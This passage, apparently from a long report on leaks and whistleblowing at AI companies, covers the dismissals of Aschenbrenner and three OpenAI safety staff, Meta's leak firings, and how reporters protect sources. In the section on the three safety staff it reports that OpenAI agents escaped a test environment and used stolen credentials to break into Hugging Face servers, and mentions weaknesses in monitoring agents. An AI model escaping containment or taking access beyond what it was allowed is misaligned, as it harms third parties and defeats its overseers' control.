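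Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of its model weights and research secrets "egregiously insufficient". He showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, most of whom said it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Human resources then gave him an official warning.

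Several months later OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner over another document, on preparedness and security, which he had shared with researchers outside the company. He said that such sharing was "totally normal" at OpenAI then and that he had taken out anything sensitive. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He also said the company told him it would have warned him rather than fired him if not for the earlier memo to the board.

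He argued that the line revealed nothing, because OpenAI had already published its aim of solving alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) within four years. This is a fairly good answer. A target for safety research isn't quite the same as a company's planning date for AGI, so OpenAI could have had some reason to treat the line as confidential, but it's hard to see how a competitor would have used it.

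Aschenbrenner said that before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had done during the boardroom crisis. He was one of very few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. If the lawyer did ask those questions, OpenAI's interest went beyond a single document.

Almost all of this account comes from Aschenbrenner. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, found it damning if true and complete, but warned that it was only one side of the story and that OpenAI had not replied after more than a week. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that Aschenbrenner was right. Outsiders would need to see the warning, the memo and the shared document to judge the case. The account also doesn't explain why OpenAI fired Izmailov.

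If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI punished him partly for sending directors a memo about poor security. That was closer to whistleblowing and was not a leak, though the law may not have protected it. Sharing the second document with outsiders was a leak only if he lacked permission. He thought company custom allowed him to share it, but OpenAI evidently disagreed.

### Meta's rule against leaks

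Meta was more open about having fired employees, though not about the details. In February 2025 it confirmed a report by The Verge that it had fired roughly 20 employees for "sharing confidential information outside the company", and said it expected to fire more. Its spokesperson said Meta regularly tells staff not to leak internal information, "no matter the intent", according to eNCA's *Meta fires employees for leaks amid Zuckerberg's Trump pivot*.

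The dismissals came after a series of news reports about Mark Zuckerberg's meetings with staff. In one of those meetings, he told employees he would be less forthcoming because "everything I say leaks".

The coverage doesn't name the 20 or so dismissed employees or include a response from any of them. eNCA wrote that they had leaked to the media, but Meta's statement is broader and could cover someone who told a friend, an investor or a competitor. Meta did not say what the employees had revealed or how it had identified them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company dismissed people who exposed wrongdoing, people who passed on gossip about a meeting, or both.

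A rule that ignores intent is easy to apply, because Meta doesn't have to decide whether an employee acted from conscience, and someone with a grudge can't avoid dismissal by claiming to be a whistleblower. But the rule also treats an employee who reveals a danger the same as one who reveals a product. US law overrides such a rule in some cases, such as reports to the SEC.

TechRadar's *Meta says it has fired several employees for leaking internal data* reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff the company was "making progress on catching people", and that this remark was also leaked. Bosworth also told them that leaks are more likely to make Meta resist change than to pressure it into changing. Six months later, however, Meta changed its chatbot rules on children after Reuters asked about them. Bosworth's claim may still be true of decisions that Meta's executives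 are happy to defend in public.

### OpenAI and the three safety employees

The autumn 2026 dismissals are much better documented because the people OpenAI fired responded in detail under their own names. They were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who were safety researchers, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, had taken part in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the site's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published a detailed report in late August.

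Both men also studied monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing or planning, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. On 1 September The Information reported on concerns that OpenAI's latest Astra model was hard to monitor.

That month all three also wrote publicly about the dangers of AI, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes several of their posts. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. Wang warned about speeding towards AI that improves itself. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so.

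On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three people. According to Sinkewicz, the paper's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that some of the information concerned how OpenAI's systems are built. OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three people who "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not name the organisation or the three people, whose names the *Journal* published.

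The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, and each also posted an explanation on X. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they broke the company's rules at the time.

| Matter in dispute | The employees' account | What OpenAI has said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's communication with METR | OpenAI told him orally that this was why it was firing him, and gave no details. Talking to METR was his job. | The misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator |
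| Balesni's contact with safety organisations | OpenAI told him he spoke to them too much and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details. | The same |
| An executive's email that Wang opened | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. | Nothing specific |
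| The article about Astra | They were not the source and do not know who was. | Nothing specific |
| A "board-level memo" that they supposedly shared | They heard this only as a rumour. Nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them. | Nothing specific |

OpenAI sent its staff a memo by an unnamed research leader on 7 October, the day before the three published their letter. The research leader praised the three's work and said OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The memo also contained OpenAI's clearest denial of retaliation: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

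On 9 October, OpenAI said publicly that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the episode a significant breach of trust. It also said the work could not continue "without a high degree of trust" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026).

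OpenAI also told reporters that it had found a "pattern of misconduct". But it did not directly answer when the technology site TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

### How well each account stands up

Wang's explanation should be the easiest to check, because OpenAI should have dated records if she asked the IT department to remove her access, reported the problem again and messaged the executive within minutes. OpenAI has neither confirmed nor disputed these details. Even if she opened the message deliberately, that would be improper access, and it would be a leak only if she also passed on what she had read. OpenAI has not publicly accused her of passing it on.

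Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and understood that senior people supported it. They could confirm this, but the letter doesn't name them. Even if they did, their general support wouldn't prove they had approved everything he sent. Korbak's position is harder to assess because he says OpenAI gave him no examples and put nothing in writing. METR, which knows what he told its researchers, declined to comment to NPR.

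On 22 October, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

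The Signal chats give some support to OpenAI's claim about company procedures. An employer can reasonably worry when staff discuss sensitive work in messages it can't read later. But an employee can use an unapproved app without revealing anything confidential, and the missing messages might have cleared the person who sent them. Disappearing messages also don't show an intention to leak; Sutskever, for example, had used disappearing email to prevent a leak.

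OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. Describing the information could reveal it to competitors, and a public list of accusations could hurt the former employees' careers or lead to a lawsuit. These reasons don't explain why OpenAI could not tell TechCrunch which policy it had applied. They are also less convincing as grounds for not explaining the dismissals privately to the three. Balesni invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not, because he believed the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext.

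Without the policy, the messages or the investigators' findings, outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that the three shared something they plainly should not have, or it may have punished them for ordinary work that had become inconvenient. It might also have had a strong case against one of the three and a weak one against another.

### Permission to talk to an evaluator

OpenAI had made Korbak its technical contact for METR, so he had permission to talk to METR, but not necessarily to share everything it might find useful. An evaluator trying to understand why agents escaped from a test may want to know how the agents work, and that could be one of the company's most valuable secrets. Bloomberg's source described roughly this kind of information, though it's unclear which of the three supposedly shared it.

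In their letter, Korbak and colleagues argue that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". This is plausible, since few companies had ever investigated an attack by their own AI systems with outsiders present. But it also weakens their defence a little, because a cautious employee might have asked for written approval if the rules were still unsettled, and the letter doesn't mention any.

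OpenAI, however, says its policies were clear. Both claims could be partly true if the company had a clear general rule about sensitive information but no clear rule about what the METR investigators could see.

Balesni and Aschenbrenner defended themselves in much the same way, two years apart. Each says he removed the sensitive parts of a document before sharing it and that OpenAI's working norms allowed him to share the rest. The weakness is that the person who wants to share the document also decides what is sensitive. A colleague might notice that a harmless-looking sentence reveals a training method. OpenAI could require a second person to approve each document, but this would slow an investigation that may be urgent, and a manager could block a document because its findings are embarrassing.

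Constantin pointed out that the timing was awkward for OpenAI, which was promising outside testers more access while dismissing staff for allegedly giving information to an outside tester. On 12 September, Altman had committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The three dismissed employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR or to restrict what auditors could see.

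OpenAI says it is still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. EconoTimes reported that by 23 October the company was finalising contracts with safety assessors but had given no date. The dismissals did not stop METR from publishing weaknesses it had found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. However, METR had finished that testing on 11 August, well before the dismissals, so the publication is weak evidence about its current access.

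### The leak the three say they opposed

Korbak and colleagues denied that they were behind The Information's article. In support, they said it had damaged their own work, which included trying to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor.

They did not explain how the article did this. Perhaps competitors became less willing to accept limits after reading that OpenAI might already have built such a model. OpenAI's executives may also have become more nervous about letting staff discuss the subject with other companies. Either way, the claim makes it somewhat less likely that they were the source, though people sometimes leak things that turn out to hurt their own cause.

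The public still learned something important from the article. The three themselves mention a "drop" in the monitorability of Astra-class models when they describe Korbak's job in the letter, though they refer only to "supposed" new architectures and do not confirm that OpenAI had adopted one. An insider who thought customers and regulators ought to know about the drop may have had the same fears as the three, and disagreed with them only about whether to warn people publicly or negotiate in private.

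The three also said they had not told the press about their own dismissal. If so, someone else gave reporters confidential information about employees whom OpenAI was accusing of mishandling such information. This may have been an authorised leak or the work of a colleague upset about the dismissals. Readers heard the accusation on 1 October but had to wait a week for a full reply. Similarly, the single source for The Information's 2024 story supplied an accusation that Aschenbrenner did not answer at length until June.

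*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) relied largely on documents and named people, including the letter, the posts on X and OpenAI's statements. Readers could compare these directly, which is rarely possible with an anonymous account. But the named sources did not settle the matter, because OpenAI still held the evidence that would.

### The claim of a chilling effect

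Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and to work in ways that OpenAI had previously encouraged. Wang wrote on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if, as OpenAI says, it does not fire people for raising concerns. The effect depends on what the remaining employees believe rather than on the company's motive. If OpenAI dismissed the three for a serious breach of policy, their colleagues could still become afraid, because they do not know what the breach was.

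Some evidence supports OpenAI's account of its motive. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", so the company had many outspoken staff to punish if it wanted to. The Straits Times reported that executives ignored two employees who warned them about poor security before the models escaped. Ignoring the warnings was a serious failing, but it is different from firing the employees who gave them.

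That all three had posted about safety in September is weaker evidence than it may seem. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a third of OpenAI's safety staff had posted similar warnings, the chance that three people picked at random had all done so would be (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 4%. But an investigation into contact with outside safety groups would not pick people at random. Staff who work closely with those groups probably also speak publicly more often. If four in five of them had posted such warnings, the chance would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

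The evidence that other staff are afraid is thin, because most of it comes from three former OpenAI employees who have a dispute with the company. They may well have heard it from friends who still work there, and their explanation is believable. An engineer who learns that OpenAI fired METR's contact, apparently without written reasons, might reasonably decide to share less with METR or let someone else answer its questions.

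The dismissals did not stop everyone from talking to reporters. A month later, Reuters had five sources for its story about OpenAI's shared code, though some or all of them may have left the company. The more serious effect could be that staff talk to evaluators less, which outsiders would not notice. OpenAI could test this by comparing how often staff shared material with evaluators, or reported safety concerns, before and after October.

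The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do this without revealing anything about their case. Staff would then know what they could safely share, even if they never learned why OpenAI had dismissed their colleagues.

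## How reporters protect their sources

OpenAI's security staff found the dismissed safety employees' Signal chats by asking to see their phones, without breaking any encryption. To protect an insider, a reporter has to find a safe way to communicate and keep clues to the source's identity out of the article, and may have to resist a court order to reveal it.

### Phones and messages

Reporters ask insiders to use a personal phone and a home or mobile connection because an employer may be able to monitor a work laptop, a work phone and the office network. An employer can still ask to see a personal phone, and an employee who refuses may lose their job.

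An ordinary call creates metadata, such as a record of who contacted whom and when, even on a personal phone. In November 2025 the US Justice Department demanded that AT&T hand over subscriber information and toll records (lists of calls) for the freelance journalist Matthew Cole, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*. Cole had helped report a *New York Times* story about a failed American military operation in North Korea. Investigators can compare the numbers in toll records with a list of people who knew about the operation, though the records don't show what anyone said.

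Only the people in a Signal conversation can read it, and the company behind the app keeps almost no metadata, according to *Locking down Signal*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation's guide for journalists. So a court order to Signal would produce very little.

The phones themselves are weak points, since anyone holding an unlocked phone can read its messages, and a locked one may still display the sender's name in a notification. Signal calls normally connect the two phones directly, so each person could see the other's internet address unless they choose a setting that sends calls through Signal's servers. The foundation also warns that Signal isn't designed to defeat live surveillance of metadata.

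Disappearing messages delete themselves from both phones after a time the users choose, often between 30 seconds and four weeks, whereas deleting a message by hand may leave it on the other person's phone. The timer doesn't remove messages sent before someone switched it on, and it can't stop someone from photographing the screen.

Encryption doesn't prevent human mistakes. In March 2025, senior US officials accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a Signal group where they were discussing air strikes. A digital security trainer uses the episode as a warning to journalists in the National Press Foundation's *Getting the Right Signal About Secure Messaging Apps*. Insiders should also choose a display name before joining a group, because other members can see any later change, as Shelton warns in *Signal chats cited in Minneapolis protest indictment*.

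Many newsrooms use SecureDrop, free software that the Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains, to receive documents from strangers. The source opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page in Tor Browser, which passes the connection through several relay computers so that the newsroom never sees the source's internet address. The source doesn't need to give a name, an email address or a phone number. SecureDrop assigns the source a random codename of several words, which the source uses to come back and read replies. The newsroom's server stores messages and files in encrypted form, and a reporter decrypts them on a computer that stays offline or in an isolated part of a computer.

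SecureDrop doesn't hide what a source did before the upload, such as copying the file from a monitored work laptop. A source who never gives a name is also harder to check, and the forged Uber Eats paper showed why checking matters.

Even careful sources can be exposed through a reporter's devices. Hannah Natanson of *The Washington Post* posted her contact details on a Reddit forum for federal workers, and whistleblowers began contacting her on Signal, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Was the FBI Raid on a Washington Post Reporter's Home*. On 14 January 2026, the FBI searched her home during an investigation of one government contractor. Agents took her phone, two laptops, an audio recorder, a hard drive and her watch. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026) reports that a judge later ordered the court, not the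 government, to search the devices, because most of the material came from confidential sources who had nothing to do with the case. Reporters can reduce this risk by keeping fewer messages, but they may need those messages to defend the story.

### What to leave out

An article can expose its source even if nobody finds the source's messages with the reporter. The company can identify the source by comparing the facts in the story with its access lists, either by hand or with a tool like OpenAI's version of ChatGPT.

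Suppose 2,000 employees know that their company has delayed a model. Of those, 300 know that it failed a safety test, and 12 of the 300 were at a meeting where the chief executive argued for releasing it anyway. One of the 12 tells a reporter everything.

| What the article reports | People who knew all of it | What readers don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| The delay, the failed test and the meeting | 12 | Nothing is missing |
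| The delay and the failed test | 300 | That the chief executive wanted to release the model anyway |
| Only the delay | 2,000 | That safety had anything to do with it |

If the reporter leaves the meeting out of the story and the company has no other evidence, each person's chance of being the source falls from 1 in 12 to 1 in 300. But the story also loses its most important fact. This problem is common because companies tend to restrict their most embarrassing information to a few people.

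Reporters can paraphrase a message or withhold the file to hide which copy they saw, but if they report on a meeting, the company still learns that someone described it. Calling the source "a person familiar with the matter" also gives little protection if only 12 people knew about it.

Delaying a story can help protect its source. If the people at a leaked meeting tell their teams about it over the next fortnight, 100 people may know by the time the story appears. A delay also puts time between publication and the day the source opened a file or called the reporter. But the public may spend that fortnight using an unsafe model, and another newspaper may publish first.

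Before asking a company for comment, a reporter has to decide whether to leave out a meeting to protect a source. Asking about the meeting would show the company that someone has talked about it, even if the article never mentions it.

Two websites that covered Apple handled the same leak differently in November 2004. PowerPage published a drawing of an unreleased audio device, codenamed Asteroid, that looked identical to one in Apple's confidential slides, except that the caption "Apple Need to Know Confidential" had been replaced with the website's address. Four days later, Apple Insider published an artist's version in a different colour, from a different angle and with slightly different connectors. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), the California Court of Appeal noted that even if the second drawing ultimately came from the slides, it gave little reason to think that Apple Insider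 had a copy of them. Apple Insider's readers still learned roughly what the device would look like, but they had less evidence that the picture was authentic.

### Apple's search for its leaker

Apple sued the unknown people behind the Asteroid leak and got a judge's permission to subpoena the websites and PowerPage's email provider for the leakers' identities. Jason O'Grady, who ran PowerPage, and two others asked an appeals court to block the subpoenas, and won on three grounds.

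First, the federal Stored Communications Act did not allow the email provider to hand over the messages in response to Apple's civil subpoena. The Act protects the contents of messages, but not necessarily their metadata.

California's reporter's shield, part of the state constitution, protected the websites' publishers directly. It bars courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source or reveal unpublished information. Apple argued that the sites weren't engaged in "legitimate" journalism because they merely copied its material. The judges refused to decide which news was legitimate, and held that the shield covered news websites as well as newspapers.

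The court also applied a constitutional privilege that a judge can override after weighing several factors. Some favoured Apple, since the question of who took a trade secret is central to a lawsuit over its theft. But Apple lost because it had not exhausted other ways to find the source. Its investigators had interviewed 29 employees who knew about the slides, and all denied leaking, but Apple had not questioned any of them under oath. It had searched its email servers but did not show whether it had checked for printouts or for copies on discs or memory devices.

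Apple said its employees had to tell the truth or risk losing their jobs. The court pointed out that the threat gave a leaker little reason to be honest, since confessing would presumably get them fired too. It also objected to companies using the courts as "a tool and adjunct of an employer's personnel department".

*O'Grady* would help a reporter in California who revealed an AI company's release date, but it might help less if the reporter revealed how the company trained its model. The judges compared Apple's plan to release Asteroid to a secret plan to sell a new breakfast cereal, which they considered more newsworthy than the cereal's recipe. They also rejected Apple's claim that trade secrets can never be a matter of public interest, and that part of the ruling would help a reporter who had exposed a dangerous practice.

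The decision has other limits. Apple had not sued the journalists. A company that did so could argue that it needed their evidence to prove its case. The shield would still prevent a contempt order, but a journalist who is a defendant may face other penalties for withholding evidence. Today's AI companies can also search their records much more thoroughly than Apple did in 2004, so if a search fails, they can more easily persuade a judge that only the reporter can supply the name.

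### No federal shield

Congress has never passed a federal shield law, and state shield laws may not apply when a company brings a federal claim in federal court. Federal judges recognise only a limited reporter's privilege, which varies across the country.

Reporters can be fined for refusing to name their sources, as Catherine Herridge was. In 2017 she reported for Fox News on an FBI investigation of Yanping Chen, a scientist whom prosecutors never charged. Chen sued the government over the disclosure and subpoenaed Herridge for her sources. When Herridge refused to name them, a judge fined her $800 a day. She had paid $14,400, or 18 days' worth, before a judge suspended the fines in August 2026 and returned the money while she asked the Supreme Court to hear her case. Stern (2026) argues in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that a loss would make it easy for anyone with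 a lawsuit to expose a reporter's sources. Stern works for the Freedom of the Press Foundation and is not neutral, but the danger to AI reporting is real because an AI company could also file a lawsuit and subpoena a reporter. Chen argues that someone in the government may have broken the law by revealing her private information, and that she can't prove it without the source's name.

### When the government investigates

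The Justice Department can use subpoenas and search warrants, which a company's security team cannot. In spring 2025 it withdrew rules that had protected journalists in most leak investigations. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote in a memo, *Updated Policy Regarding Obtaining Information*, that the news media "must answer subpoenas" when the department authorises them.

The replacement rules, *Policy regarding obtaining information* in the Code of Federal Regulations, normally require the attorney general to approve a subpoena to a journalist, an order for a journalist's phone records or a search warrant. Investigators should already have tried to get the information elsewhere, and it should be essential to the case. They are supposed to notify the journalist before taking records from a phone company, but the attorney general can delay the notice for up to 90 days after the government receives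 them. By then a source may have sent many more messages. By their own terms, the rules create no right that anyone can enforce in court.

The department used these powers repeatedly in 2026, with mixed results. It subpoenaed reporters at *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, then withdrew the subpoenas for unclear reasons, according to *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say* (Richer and Tucker, 2026). NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026) reports that the department dropped subpoenas to *New York Times* journalists in July after a judge challenged almost every part of its approach. But that same month, a magistrate judge recommended that Cole lose his challenge to a subpoena for his sources. The government had also secretly obtained his phone records, according to the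 Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist’s sources*. Such records can expose a source even if a subpoena is withdrawn or defeated.

None of these investigations concerned an AI company. A leak about a missed revenue target is very unlikely to lead to one, but AI companies also do military work, and officials could treat details of a model's hacking abilities as a national security secret. The rules have a special provision for leaks of national defence or classified information, which requires the head of the agency concerned to certify that the information was properly classified. The general provisions also cover other crimes, and stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, so the attorney general could in principle approve a subpoena over a purely commercial leak. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) also reads the policy as covering leaks of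 unclassified information.

An employee who leaks a company secret usually risks dismissal and a lawsuit, but if it is also a defence secret, the employee risks prison. The added risk would be much more serious for the employee than for the newspaper. A reporter should therefore ask early, preferably before receiving the material, whether any of it came from government work.

### Help from outside the newsroom

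Some insiders need advice before they are ready to speak to a reporter. A lawyer is a better first choice for that advice than a reporter, partly because the reporter wants the story and partly because the law protects what a client tells a lawyer more strongly than what a source tells a reporter.

AIWI connects insiders with free legal help and offers grants towards their defence. Insiders who use its Third Opinion service stay anonymous and help choose the experts who answer their questions. An engineer could ask whether a certain kind of test failure is normal without identifying the model. The answer could prevent a mistaken leak or make the engineer more confident that the danger is real. But a very specific question may reveal where the engineer works, because the field is so small.

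Psst.org, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, runs an encrypted "safe" where workers can leave information. Its staff look for others who have raised the same concern, so that nobody has to come forward alone. The Signals Network provides legal and psychological help and also works with news organisations. These groups can't give employees more legal protection than the law does, and contacting them from a work laptop is as risky as contacting a newspaper from one.

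### When only a few people knew

If an article includes a fact that only five people knew, the company can suspect all five. No app, careful wording or court ruling can prevent that. The company may question them all, and the four who said nothing may suffer too. The reporter can leave the fact out, wait until more people know it, or find it in a record that many people can open, but otherwise the source has to accept being a suspect.

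Before the source hands anything over, the reporter should explain that the newsroom can promise not to reveal the source's name but can't promise that the company won't work it out.

To judge the risk, the reporter should ask how many people knew each fact, whether the source opened or printed the document recently, and whether the source has already complained about the subject at work. An employee who objected in writing last week will be an obvious suspect whatever the article says. The source should also know that the company may ask them directly whether they spoke to the press. If there is a lawsuit, they may have to answer under oath, when lying is a crime. The reporter and the source can then decide together which facts the article may use. If the source can't risk being suspected, the reporter should leave out a fact known to only five people, even if it is the best part of the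 story.
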